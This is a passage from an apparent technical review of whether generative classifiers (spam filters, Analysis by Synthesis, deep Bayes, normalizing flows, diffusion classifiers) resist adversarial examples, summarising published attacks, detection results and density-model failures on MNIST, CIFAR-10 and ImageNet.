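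Without an attack, logistic regression was more accurate than naive Bayes, missing 31% fewer spam messages when both filters were set to block 10% of legitimate mail. But it relied more heavily on a few features. Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. The feature most useful to a spammer then had a weight of −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in logistic regression. Even a spammer who knew all the weights would therefore need at least eight changes to get the median message past naive Bayes, but possibly only two to get it past logistic regression.

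Naive Bayes was usually the easier target for a spammer who had to guess which words to add. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because many spammers were already doing it. Words that were common in a public collection of English but rare in published spam worked much better. The table gives the estimated number of these words needed to get the median blocked message through the filter.

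| Source of ordinary English | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news articles | 112 | 735 |
| Written British English | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken British English | 159 | 256 |
| Internet newsgroup messages from 1992 | 257 | 149 |

Naive Bayes has this weakness because it is generative. Its weights are ratios of word frequencies, which a spammer can estimate from public text without seeing the filter. The weights of logistic regression also depend on how words occur together in the training mail, so they are harder to estimate. But when the spammer could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked, adding about 30 words got half of the blocked spam past either filter.

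### A Boltzmann machine

Naive Bayes is so crude that its failure is weak evidence about better generative models. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) tested a more flexible one on MNIST to see whether generative training protects a classifier, either by constraining it more or by making it confident only on realistic inputs.

They chose a deep Boltzmann machine, a network that scores how well an image, a label and a set of hidden units fit together. To classify an image, it holds the pixels fixed and repeatedly updates its estimates of the hidden units and the label. This model suited the test because it needs no separate discriminative classifier on top and an attacker can compute gradients through the whole procedure.

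"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports an attack on a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model trained to fill in missing pixels and labels. The model mislabelled 0.88% of ordinary MNIST test images and 97.5% of adversarial ones with an L-infinity budget of 0.25. Generative training is therefore not enough by itself to make a classifier robust. But the result covers only this model, so another way of modelling the classes could still do better.

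### How Analysis by Synthesis classifies a digit

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, built a classifier called Analysis by Synthesis, which redraws its input as each of the ten digits and picks the digit whose version matches the input best.

It uses a variational autoencoder for each digit, made up of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a code of eight numbers, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises codes that are far from a standard normal distribution. The reward and penalty together give a lower bound on log p(x|y), the log-density of image x given digit y.

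The encoder is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker could fool it into choosing a bad code. Schott and colleagues therefore use it only in training. To classify an image x, the system does the following for each digit y:

1. It decodes 8,000 random codes and keeps the one with the best score.
2. It improves that code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. It records the final score, which approximates

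   ℓ_y(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_y(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − K(z) ] + C.

Here z is the code, G_y(z) is the image that the decoder for digit y produces from it, σ is the assumed noise in each pixel, K(z) is the penalty on unusual codes and C is a constant. The system picks the digit with the highest score. Classifying one image takes about 80,000 decodings and 500 steps of gradient descent.

The system turns the scores into probabilities by scaling and exponentiating them, adding a small constant η to each, and dividing by the total. If the image resembles none of the digits, η is much larger than all the exponentiated scores, so every digit gets a probability near 10%. Without η, the least bad match could still get a probability close to 100%. Adding η changes only the system's confidence, not which digit ranks first.

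Schott and colleagues also tested a version called Binary ABS, which first turns every pixel black or white. It multiplies each digit's score by a factor between 0.96 and 1.06 that is learned by discriminative training, so it is not purely generative.

### Why a small change has a limited effect

The squared distance in the score comes from assuming Gaussian noise of the same size in every pixel. Using this distance limits what an attacker can achieve with a small change, because moving an image by an L2 distance of ε changes its distance to any fixed drawing by at most ε.

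Suppose the best drawing of the correct digit is at distance a from the image, and the closest drawing of any other digit is at distance d. After the attack, the correct digit's drawing is at most a + ε away, and every drawing of another digit is at least d − ε away. Leaving aside the penalty on unusual codes, the label can change only if

ε ≥ (d − a)/2.

With a = 3 and d = 6, for instance, no perturbation shorter than 1.5 can fool the classifier. The code penalty can reduce this bound somewhat, and Schott and colleagues include it in their calculation. On the MNIST test images, their lower bound on the L2 change needed to fool the model averages 0.69 for Analysis by Synthesis and 0.60 for Binary ABS. Hein and Andriushchenko had previously guaranteed an average lower bound of 0.48 for a discriminative network with a similar clean accuracy of 99%.

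The bound holds for every attack, including those that don't use gradients, as long as the search finds the best code for each digit. Schott and colleagues expect this to be nearly true because the codes have only eight dimensions. But an attacker could look for images on which the search fails to find the best code for the correct digit, and the bound would not cover them.

The guarantee comes mainly from assuming equal noise in every pixel. This prevents the score from depending steeply on directions in which the training images hardly vary, and that steep dependence caused the tilted boundary. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no trained model of the classes, but it has the same kind of guarantee, with stored training images in place of the drawings.

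### The attacks on Analysis by Synthesis

A guaranteed minimum can be far below the perturbation an attacker needs, so Schott and colleagues also ran many attacks. They compared their classifiers with an ordinary CNN, a CNN with black-and-white inputs, a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. They used the L0 norm, which counts how many pixels the attacker changes, as well as L2 and L-infinity.

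The search makes it impractical to differentiate through the whole classifier, so Schott and colleagues could not use the usual white-box attacks. Instead, they estimated gradients numerically by changing one pixel at a time and measuring the effect. They also ran transfer and decision-based attacks, and designed an attack specifically for their model that moves the image step by step towards the best drawing of another digit. For each image, they kept the smallest successful change that any attack found.

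Each cell below gives the median change needed to fool the classifier, followed by its robust accuracy within a fixed budget.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L2 (budget 1.5) | L-infinity (budget 0.3) | L0 (budget 12 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.1% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| CNN, black-and-white inputs | 98.5% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |
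| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |
| Analysis by Synthesis | 99.0% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |

Analysis by Synthesis was clearly the most robust under L2. The adversarially trained network did well under L-infinity, the norm used in its training, but was the easiest to fool by changing a few pixels. Its median L2 score was close to the nearest-neighbour classifier's.

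The L-infinity results are much less favourable to the generative approach. Under perturbations of up to 0.3, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS) kept only 8% accuracy. Binary ABS kept 77%, but much of that probably comes from converting the pixels to black and white, which alone raised the CNN from 0% to 64%. MNIST pixels are mostly near 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 rarely moves one past the cut-off at 0.5. The same step appears to hurt Binary ABS under L2, where the median perturbation needed to fool it is 1.3, compared with 2.3 for ABS.

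The ranking under L-infinity also depends on the budget. The adversarially trained network beats Binary ABS at 0.3, the limit used in its training, but Schott and colleagues report that Binary ABS would be far ahead at 0.35. Binary ABS also has the higher median, 0.44 against 0.34, and the medians don't depend on a cut-off.

These figures are only as reliable as the attacks used to measure them. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median L2 change above 5 for their network, but a decision-based attack reduced it to 1.4. The same attack needed a median change of 6.0 against Binary ABS, while another attack with numerically estimated gradients needed only 1.4. For Analysis by Synthesis, the best single attack needed 2.4 and the attack designed specially for the model needed 2.7, so knowing the model's structure had not yet helped the attacker. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that the lack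 of usable gradients may give their model an unfair advantage, and they promised to release it so that others could test it.

### Deep Bayes and its seven models

Li and colleagues had argued that generative classifiers should resist attacks that move images off the data manifold, and they built a set of models to test this. They call the generative ones deep Bayes classifiers. Each is a single model that relates an image x, a label y and a hidden code z.

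The way one factors the joint probability of these three variables determines whether the classifier is generative. Li and colleagues compared seven factorizations.

| Name | Factors | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| GFZ | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z,y) | Generative |
| GFY | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z,y) | Generative |
| GBZ | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z) | Generative |
| GBY | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z) | Generative |
| DFX | p(x) p(z\|x) p(y\|z,x) | Discriminative |
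| DBX | p(x) p(z\|x) p(y\|z) | Discriminative |
| DFZ | p(z) p(x\|z) p(y\|z,x) | Intermediate |

A middle B in a model's name stands for "bottleneck", because all information between image and label must pass through the code. In DFX and DBX, the factor p(x) is the same for every label and cancels, so these models can't be used to tell whether an image is unusual. DFZ models the image, but it predicts the label with a network that takes the image as direct input.

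Bayes' rule requires p(x, y), which means summing over every possible code. Li and colleagues approximate the sum by importance sampling. For each label y, an encoder q proposes ten codes z₁ to z₁₀ that might explain the image, and the classifier computes

p(x, y) ≈ (1/10) Σ p(x, z_k, y) / q(z_k | x, y).

Dividing by q corrects for the encoder producing some codes more often than others. This takes much less computation than trying 8,000 codes per class, but the result is random, so the same image can get a different score each time.

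They also added three detectors that reject suspicious inputs. The first rejects an image if p(x) is too low. The second rejects it if p(x, y) is too low for the predicted label, which catches an image that is plausible overall but not as a member of that class. The third rejects it if the KL divergence between the classifier's output probabilities and the average output for the predicted class is too large. It needs no density, so it also works with discriminative classifiers. They set each detector's threshold to reject 5% of clean training images.

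### How robust deep Bayes looked at first

Li and colleagues tested the models on MNIST and on telling airplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10 photographs. They also tested a Bayesian neural network, a discriminative classifier that randomly switches off some of its units and averages the results. The table gives accuracy under white-box L-infinity attacks by projected gradient descent (PGD). The "momentum" column shows results for a variant of PGD in which each step partly continues in the direction of earlier steps.

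| Classifier | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.2 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | MNIST, ε = 0.3, momentum | Airplane or frog, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 86.7% | 37.7% | 7.7% | 9.0% | 67.7% |
| GFY | 79.7% | 27.4% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 67.9% |
| GBZ | 85.1% | 57.4% | 32.5% | 5.6% | 83.9% |
| GBY | 86.7% | 35.9% | 9.0% | 1.5% | 67.3% |
| DFX | 47.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| DBX | 58.0% | 18.3% | 6.0% | 19.7% | 4.2% |
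| DFZ | 49.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Bayesian neural network | 83.2% | 12.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 19.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the generative classifiers are generally more robust than the discriminative ones, and most of the table supports this. But on a sample of 1,000 MNIST images, PGD with a budget of 0.3 still reduced the four generative classifiers to between 2% and 30% accuracy. The adversarially trained network in Schott and colleagues' tests kept 88% accuracy at the same budget.

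The advantage on MNIST also shrinks if one counts only the stronger of the two attacks. At a perturbation size of 0.3, the generative classifiers keep between 1.5% and 7.7% accuracy, while DBX, which is discriminative, keeps 6.0%. GBZ's accuracy falls from 32.5% to 5.6% when the attacker adds momentum, so the higher figure reflected a weak attack. At 0.1, the generative classifiers are much more accurate than DFX, DBX and DFZ, but the Bayesian neural network does about as well as the generative classifiers. Randomness in the outputs of that network and the deep Bayes classifiers may account for some of their apparent robustness.

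On airplanes and frogs, the gap is much wider. Under PGD at 0.05, the weakest generative classifier still labelled 67.3% of the images correctly, compared with 19.7% for the best discriminative one. The generative classifiers were less accurate without an attack, at 89% to 92% compared with 95% to 97% for the others, but the attack results cover only images that every model had labelled correctly.

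Adversarial examples also transferred better between classifiers of the same kind than between generative and discriminative ones. On MNIST, PGD examples that fooled GFZ at a perturbation size of 0.3 reduced the other generative classifiers to 18% to 29% accuracy, and the discriminative classifiers DFX, DBX and DFZ to 50% to 54%. The two groups therefore seem to have learned noticeably different decision boundaries.

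### What the detectors caught

On MNIST, density-based detectors worked well against attackers who didn't know about them, catching between 84% and 99% of successful PGD attacks on the generative classifiers at a perturbation budget of 0.3. On images of airplanes and frogs, they caught only 8% to 17% at a budget of 0.1, although changes of that size are visible. Li and colleagues attribute this to measuring reconstruction error pixel by pixel, which suits photographs poorly. They suggest that the attack found a "hole" near the model's manifold where the model's density was wrong. This resembles the counterexample of Fetaya and colleagues, in which a wrong class had too much density near genuine inputs.

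They also designed an attack that targets the classifier and a detector at once. With a budget of 0.2 on MNIST, they varied how much effort the attack put into avoiding the detector that checks p(x, y). These are the results for GBZ:

| Weight on avoiding the detector | Classifier's accuracy | Successful attacks detected | Images mislabelled and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
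| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the attack could not defeat the classifier and the detector at once, because avoiding the detector made it harder to fool the classifier. But the last column, calculated from the other two, shows that the share of images that got past both rose from 6% to 22%.

In the main experiment, GBZ kept 57.4% accuracy at this budget. In the first row, where the attack took account of the random codes but put no weight on avoiding the detector, it kept only 35.5%. The standard attack had therefore missed many adversarial examples because of the model's randomness.

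### Did gradient masking play a part?

Li and colleagues checked for gradient masking by trying attacks that don't use the classifier's own gradients. All of them did worse than white-box PGD. On the 1,000 MNIST images, for example, an attack that estimated gradients from the classifier's outputs left accuracy between 56% and 79%, compared with 2% to 30% under PGD. They concluded that masking was unlikely to explain the robustness.

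This comparison shows that the true gradient was more useful than the alternatives tested, but not that following it leads to the best attack. If a score is noisy, or includes large terms that have little to do with the label, every attack on it can do badly. A sign of trouble appeared at the largest budget, ε = 0.5, which lets an attacker turn any digit into a uniform grey square with no information about the original. PGD still left GBZ with 11.6% accuracy, about what it would get by labelling every image "1".

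### The adaptive attack on deep Bayes

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen published defences and got around all of them. One was GBZ, which Li and colleagues had found to be the most robust of their models.

Trying thousands of random perturbations reduced GBZ's accuracy on MNIST to below 50%. Tramèr and colleagues found that GBZ mislabelled an unchanged test image 5% to 10% of the time, depending on which codes it happened to draw. An attacker could therefore submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier made a mistake. Drawing more codes would fix this but slow down classification.

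They then looked at which parts of GBZ's score determined the label. The score combines how well the code reconstructs the image, how well the code predicts the label, and two terms for how probable the code is. Only the label prediction differed much between classes. In practice, GBZ classified images much as a discriminative classifier does, using a network that predicts the label from a compressed version of the image. The density of the image was part of the calculation but had little effect on the result.

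The original attacks targeted the whole noisy score. Tramèr and colleagues targeted only the part that mattered and averaged over more random codes. With a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST, their attack reduced accuracy to below 5%. Accuracy also fell below 5% for a version that sorted photographs into ten classes. The KL detector caught only about 20% of the MNIST attacks, even though they were not designed to evade it. Attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the detector succeeded about 90% of the time on MNIST, and every time once the researchers removed the randomness.

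This removes the evidence that GBZ is robust at a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, but Tramèr and colleagues did not re-test the other generative models, smaller budgets on MNIST, or the airplane-frog task, where the gap between generative and discriminative classifiers was widest. They also caution that some version of a broken defence might still help. The failure is not specific to generative classifiers, since the twelve other defences they broke included new loss functions and combinations of several networks.

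### What this means for Analysis by Synthesis

Tramèr and colleagues did not attack Analysis by Synthesis, and left it to readers to find out whether their attacks would work on it or other generative classifiers. The weakness they found in GBZ does not directly apply to Analysis by Synthesis, which has no network that predicts the label from a code. Its decision depends on how well each digit's decoder can redraw the image.

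Some of the reported results for ABS may still be too high. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changing 25 well-chosen pixels is enough to make people read an MNIST digit differently, and they doubt that any defence could be robust beyond that point. Yet the reported median number of pixels that attacks had to change to fool Binary ABS is 36. Either these L0 attacks missed smaller changes that would have fooled the model, or the model keeps its original label on some images that people would now read as another digit.

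The L2 result is better supported, because there is a limit to how far a new attack could lower it. If the search works as intended, the average change needed to fool Analysis by Synthesis is at least 0.69. The median found by attacks so far is 2.3, so a better attack could still lower it considerably.

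## Why did robustness on digits not carry over to photographs?

Photographs contain far more detail unrelated to their class than handwritten digits do. Getting the label right therefore does almost nothing to improve a generative model's score on the usual training objective, and the densities the model learns are a poor guide to whether somebody has tampered with an image. These models mislabelled many ordinary photographs even before anyone attacked them.

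### Accuracy on ordinary photographs

Li and colleagues tested deep Bayes on airplanes and frogs partly because their models did badly on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. GFZ and GFY labelled fewer than half of the test images correctly. A conditional PixelCNN++, a much deeper model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, reached 72.4%. VGG16, the ordinary discriminative network they used as a baseline, reached 93.6%.

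Fetaya and colleagues did better with flows, reaching 84.0%. A flow is a neural network that turns an image into a code of the same size without losing information. The image's density is its code's density multiplied by the factor by which the network stretches the space around the image. To use a flow as a classifier, one gives each class its own Gaussian over the codes.

All these figures date from 2019. Generative classifiers have since nearly caught up in accuracy, so low accuracy was not an unavoidable result of modelling photographs. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) reports 95.0% on CIFAR-10, against 95.4% for a discriminative baseline. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) reports 81.3% for a model that predicts an image piece by piece and averages its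 scores over many orders of the pieces. DINOv2, a strong discriminative network of similar size, reached 82.7% in the same comparison.

### What the label is worth in bits

The early models did badly because their training score adds log p(x), for the image, to log p(y|x), for the label, and the label's term is a tiny part of the total. With logarithms to base 2, the negative of each term is the number of bits that an ideal compression program based on the model would need to store the image or, given the image, the label. The table uses approximate values from the flows of Fetaya and colleagues, who padded the digits to 32 by 32 pixels.

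| | Digit (MNIST) | Photograph (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Values per image | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| Bits per value | 1 | 3.5 |
| Bits for the whole image | 1,000 | 10,750 |
| Cost of ignoring the label | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Label's share of the total | 0.3% | 0.03% |

A model that ignores the label needs log₂ 10, or 3.3, extra bits to encode each image. Spread over a photograph's 3,072 values, this is about 0.001 bits per value, too little to show up in results reported to two decimal places.

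Fetaya and colleagues add that a confident mistake can lower a model's likelihood far more than ignoring the label would. Suppose a model labels 80% of photographs correctly with complete certainty, but gives the true class a probability of one in a million on the other 20%. Each mistake adds about 20 bits of loss, so the average loss is about 4 bits. Under maximum likelihood, this model scores worse than one that ignores the label.

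With ordinary training, Fetaya and colleagues' flow reached 96.9% accuracy on MNIST but only 56.8% on CIFAR-10. A PixelCNN++ trained the same way reached 25.5% on CIFAR-10, even though it needed fewer bits per value than the flow (3.05 against 3.47, a rough comparison because the flow's figure is for padded data). Li and colleagues report 72.4% for the same family of models. In Fetaya and colleagues' version, the label only selects one of ten distributions for each new pixel, which may make the label easier to ignore.

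The simplest remedy is to give the label more weight. Fetaya and colleagues divided the image's term in the loss by 3,072, reducing it to about 3.5 bits, close to the 3.3 bits needed to specify the label. This raised the flow's accuracy to 83.2%, and a similar change raised PixelCNN++ to 85.8%. Reserving a small part of the flow's code for the label gave the 84.0%. Reweighting worsened the density estimates by roughly 200 bits per photograph for the flow and 900 for PixelCNN++.

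### A wrong label barely lowers the density

The bits argument is also a reason to doubt that a detector could catch attacked images by their low density under the wrong label. A lead of 20 bits makes a ten-class classifier 99.999% confident, but the densities of genuine photographs vary by far more than that. In the tests by Fetaya and colleagues, about a fifth of genuine CIFAR-10 images had a log density at least 1,400 bits below the average.

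A penalty of 20 bits is too small to detect amid this variation. Fetaya and colleagues computed the density of each test image under its correct label and under the most likely wrong one, and the gap was much too small for a threshold to flag the wrong label. The extra weight on the label had restored most of the accuracy, making their flows reasonably good classifiers, but it had not made a wrong label detectable.

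### Attacks on digits and photographs

Fetaya and colleagues then attacked the flows combined with a detector that rejects any image whose density is too low. The detector accepted every genuine MNIST test image and 78.6% of genuine CIFAR-10 test images. The researchers allowed an L2 change of 1.5 on digits but only 0.13 on photographs. A change of 0.13 is equivalent to altering every pixel value in a photograph by about 0.6 of a brightness step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

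They used two attacks, each in two versions. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradients to search for the smallest L2 change that produces a wrong label. Its second version adds a penalty whenever the density falls below the detector's threshold. The boundary attack is decision-based and normally starts from random noise.

The detector rejects random noise, so Fetaya and colleagues started the second version of the boundary attack from a genuine image of the target class. They treated "rejected" as an eleventh class. The attack then had to get close to the original image without ever leaving the target class or triggering the detector.

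The table shows how often each attack succeeded against the reweighted flow. For the flow with a reserved part of its code, the rates of undetected success differ by at most seven percentage points.

| Attack | Digits: fools classifier | Digits: also undetected | Photographs: fools classifier | Photographs: also undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, ignoring the detector | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
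| Gradient, evading the detector | 100% | 17% | 99% | 6% |
| Boundary, ignoring the detector | 82% | 43% | 100% | 67% |
| Boundary, evading the detector | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The contrast is sharpest in the bottom row, where the modified boundary attack never succeeded on digits but always succeeded on photographs, even though its budget for photographs was much smaller.

However, the 0% on digits overstates how secure they were. The simpler boundary attack got past both the classifier and the detector on 43% of digits, so adversarial examples within the budget existed for at least that many. The modified attack failed to find them because it could not cross the region the detector rejected. The flow itself was not robust on digits either, since the gradient attack changed the label of every one. Analysis by Synthesis had kept 80% accuracy at the same L2 budget without a detector.

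On photographs, the gradient attack had an undetected success rate of only 6% against the combined system, while the boundary attack reached 100%. An attack that uses gradients should do better than one that doesn't, so the gradient attack must have missed nearly all the undetectable adversarial examples. Li and colleagues had used a gradient attack to conclude that an attacker could not defeat their deep Bayes classifier and its detector together. Fetaya and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues had not tried the boundary attack.

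### Blends of two images

The modified boundary attack travels roughly along the line between two genuine images, so Fetaya and colleagues examined the densities on that line. They blended pairs of correctly labelled images from different classes, pixel by pixel, in varying proportions. A half-and-half blend of a truck and a horse is not a realistic photograph, so a good density model should assign it a low density.

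On 1,487 pairs of digits, the density fell steeply between the two originals, and the detector accepted every blend for only 0.5% of pairs. On 1,179 pairs of photographs, the blends had a slightly higher average density than the originals, and the detector accepted every blend. The prediction also shifted smoothly from one photograph's class to the other's, without dropping to low confidence in the middle. An attacker could therefore move from one class to another without passing through a region to which the model assigned low density.

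Fetaya and colleagues attribute the difference to variation unrelated to the class. If an image is known to be a 3, the average of all training 3s predicts most of its pixels, but knowing that a photograph shows a cat does little to predict where the cat is, how it is posed or what is behind it. Knowing the label can save an ideal model at most 3.3 bits per image on either dataset, but photographs contain about ten times as much other information.

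To test this explanation, they replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits remained as easy to recognise, because the same pixels still identified them, but the images became much harder to model. They also blurred some backgrounds to vary how hard the images were to model.

| Images | Accuracy | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| Digits on black | 99% | 1.10 |
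| Digits on heavily blurred photographs | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred photographs | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits on sharp photographs | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 84% | 3.53 |

On sharp backgrounds, the flow still labelled 98% of the digits correctly, but it assigned high densities to blends of two images, as on CIFAR-10. Irrelevant background detail is therefore enough to cause this failure, even when the classification problem is easy.

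High densities for blends cannot be the whole reason for the lack of robustness, though. Zimmermann and colleagues' score-based classifier gives blends lower densities than real photographs, yet projected gradient descent fooled it on every image they tried.

### Higher densities for images of something else

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that density models of photographs accept images they should reject before Fetaya and colleagues did. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, they trained a flow on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The flow assigned the house numbers higher densities than new CIFAR-10 images, though the researchers had expected low ones. The house numbers took an average of 2.39 bits per value, compared with 3.46 for the CIFAR-10 images, a difference of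 about 3,300 bits over a whole image.

They found the same effect in a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, so it does not come from the way flows compute densities. It also appeared when they trained on photographs of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and when they trained on faces or ImageNet and tested on house numbers. The effect does not occur in reverse. A flow trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 images lower densities than house numbers, as it should.

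Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect largely to how much the pixels vary in each dataset, and a simple Gaussian shows how this can happen. Suppose an input has 3,072 independent Gaussian values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Almost every input then lies at a distance of about 55 from the centre. An input of all zeros essentially never occurs, but its log density is about 2,200 bits higher than that of a typical input. Similarly, an image with little pixel variation can have a very high density under a model of images whose pixels vary more.

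The same effect probably contributes to the high densities of blends. Averaging two unrelated photographs halves the variance of their pixels, so a blend has lower contrast than either original.

House numbers are not adversarial examples, because nobody altered them to fool a classifier. The finding matters here because a detector that rejects images with low densities assumes that density falls with distance from real data. One remedy is a typicality test, which rejects images whose densities are unusually high or unusually low. This would catch many of the house numbers, but an attacker can aim for a density in the normal range.

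### Training with an information bottleneck

Maximum likelihood is only one way to train a generative classifier. In *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020) instead started from the information bottleneck, the principle that a network's code should keep information about the label and as little other information about the input as possible. A flow loses no information, so the principle does not seem to apply to it. They got around this by adding a tiny amount of noise to each image and measuring how well the code preserves the original image.

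As the noise shrinks, the quantity to minimise becomes, apart from a constant,

−log p(x) − β log p(y|x),

averaged over the training images. Setting β to 1 gives ordinary maximum likelihood, and a larger β puts more weight on the label. The reweighting that Fetaya and colleagues used turns out to be almost the same objective. If one writes it in this form, β is 3,073, and Ardizzone and colleagues recommend a setting equivalent to 3,072. The information bottleneck thus supplies a theoretical reason for a remedy that others had reached by trial and error.

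Ardizzone and colleagues also explain that when β is 1, training pulls each image's code towards the Gaussian of its own class but doesn't push it away from the others. The ten Gaussians therefore tend to collapse together, and the flow ends up modelling photographs in general. A larger β adds a push away from the Gaussians of the other classes.

On CIFAR-10, the flow reached 38.3% accuracy with the ordinary objective and 89.7% with the recommended setting. Training on the label term alone gave 91.3%, and a discriminative ResNet reached 93.5%. Images sampled from the frog class contained only textures, which suggests that the model recognised frogs by texture and had learned little about their shape. The experiments did not include adversarial attacks.

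### The same models on ImageNet

In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) scaled the method up to ImageNet and did test it against adversarial attacks. They trained flows that put different weights on the label, and these weights use a different scale from the β above.

| Weight on the label | Accuracy | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
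| 0 (image term only) | – | 2.59 |
| 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 |
| 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 |
| 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 |
| 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 |
| Label term only | 76.3% | 47.01 |
| ResNet-50 (discriminative) | 77.4% | – |

The most accurate flows came within about one percentage point of the ResNet, but they were no longer useful models of photographs. Storing a brightness value without compression takes 8 bits, so a flow that needs 12 or more describes photographs worse than a model that treats every brightness as equally likely. Among the flows trained to classify, only those with weights of 1 and 2 needed fewer than 8 bits, and they were 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate than the ResNet.

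Mackowiak and colleagues attacked each model on the same 200 images with the Carlini–Wagner attack, choosing a random wrong class as the target for each image. The attack succeeded on every image for every model, but it needed an L2 change roughly twice as large for the flows as for the ResNet. The flows that modelled density better generally needed the largest changes. Needing larger changes is an advantage, but most of the changes to the flows' images were still hard to see. The flows with weights of 1 and 2 were also completely confident in the wrong label.

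Their detector, a typicality test, caught many of these attacks. They then modified the attack to also steer the image's density towards the median for training images. Detection became less reliable for all the flows, though it remained fairly good at a weight of 1. For the flows with the poorest densities, it became worse than guessing.

The altered images had lower contrast everywhere, which showed how the attack had managed this. The adversarial noise reduced the density the model assigned to an image, and the loss of contrast raised it back to a typical level. The attack had exploited the same weakness that makes a model trained on images of animals and vehicles assign high density to images of house numbers.

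These detection rates may still be too favourable, because Mackowiak and colleagues used a gradient attack. In the earlier tests on CIFAR-10, that kind of attack failed to find almost all of the undetectable adversarial examples. A boundary attack might find more of them against their flows as well.

### Measuring similarity between photographs

Changing the training objective made the classifiers accurate but did not give them the large gap between distances that had protected Analysis by Synthesis on digits. That model measured the Euclidean distance from an image to its best reconstruction as the correct digit, and to its best reconstruction as any other digit. Its prediction was guaranteed to stay the same if the image changed by less than about half the difference between those distances. If a model's best reconstruction of a cat photograph is 10.0 away as a cat and 10.2 away as a dog,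 the same calculation guarantees the prediction only against changes smaller than about 0.1.

Such narrow gaps are likely with photographs because most of the distance comes from backgrounds and textures that the class does not determine. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest this as a reason why robustness differed between the two datasets. Euclidean distance is a useful measure of similarity for digits, but it agrees poorly with human judgement on photographs.

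Li and colleagues had also blamed pixel-by-pixel comparison for their detectors' weak results on photographs. They therefore fitted a generative classifier to the features that a trained VGG16 computes from an image, instead of to the pixels. This raised accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 to about 90%, and the combined classifier withstood their L-infinity attacks much better than VGG16 alone. Features from a middle layer worked better than features from a layer near the output. But Tramèr and colleagues later reduced this classifier, the ten-class version of deep Bayes, to below 5% accuracy.

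Wang (2020), in *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier*, went further and modelled only the final scores that a trained network gives the ten classes. The resulting classifier was 95.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the ResNet-18 it was built on, and it rejected more adversarial examples as the attack budget grew. Wang generated these examples with ordinary projected gradient descent, which is not designed to evade the rejection. To evade it, an attacker would only have to make the ResNet produce ten scores typical of the wrong class, because the generative model uses only those scores.

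## Are classifiers built from diffusion models robust?

Classifiers built from diffusion models can resist small L2 changes to photographs, and one version has a mathematical guarantee. The evidence conflicts for L-infinity changes. Zimmermann and colleagues found that their classifier mislabelled every attacked image. At the same attack budget, *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reported 75.7% robust accuracy, higher than that of the best adversarially trained network in its comparison. The two classifiers use the same family of models in different ways.

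### Classifying by removing noise

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by removing noise. During training, one takes a real image x, picks a noise level t at random, and mixes in Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √α_t x + σ_t ε.

As t rises, α_t shrinks and σ_t grows relative to it, until x_t is almost entirely noise. The network receives x_t and learns to predict ε. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise that the network predicts. If the network also receives each image's label during training, it learns to predict the noise given that label.

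A network with the right label should predict the noise more accurately than one with the wrong label. The diffusion classifier uses this as follows:

1. Add random noise to the input at many different levels.
2. For each candidate label, let the network predict the noise at each level.
3. Square the difference between the predicted and the actual noise, and average over the levels.
4. Choose the label with the smallest average error.

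### Why the error stands in for a density

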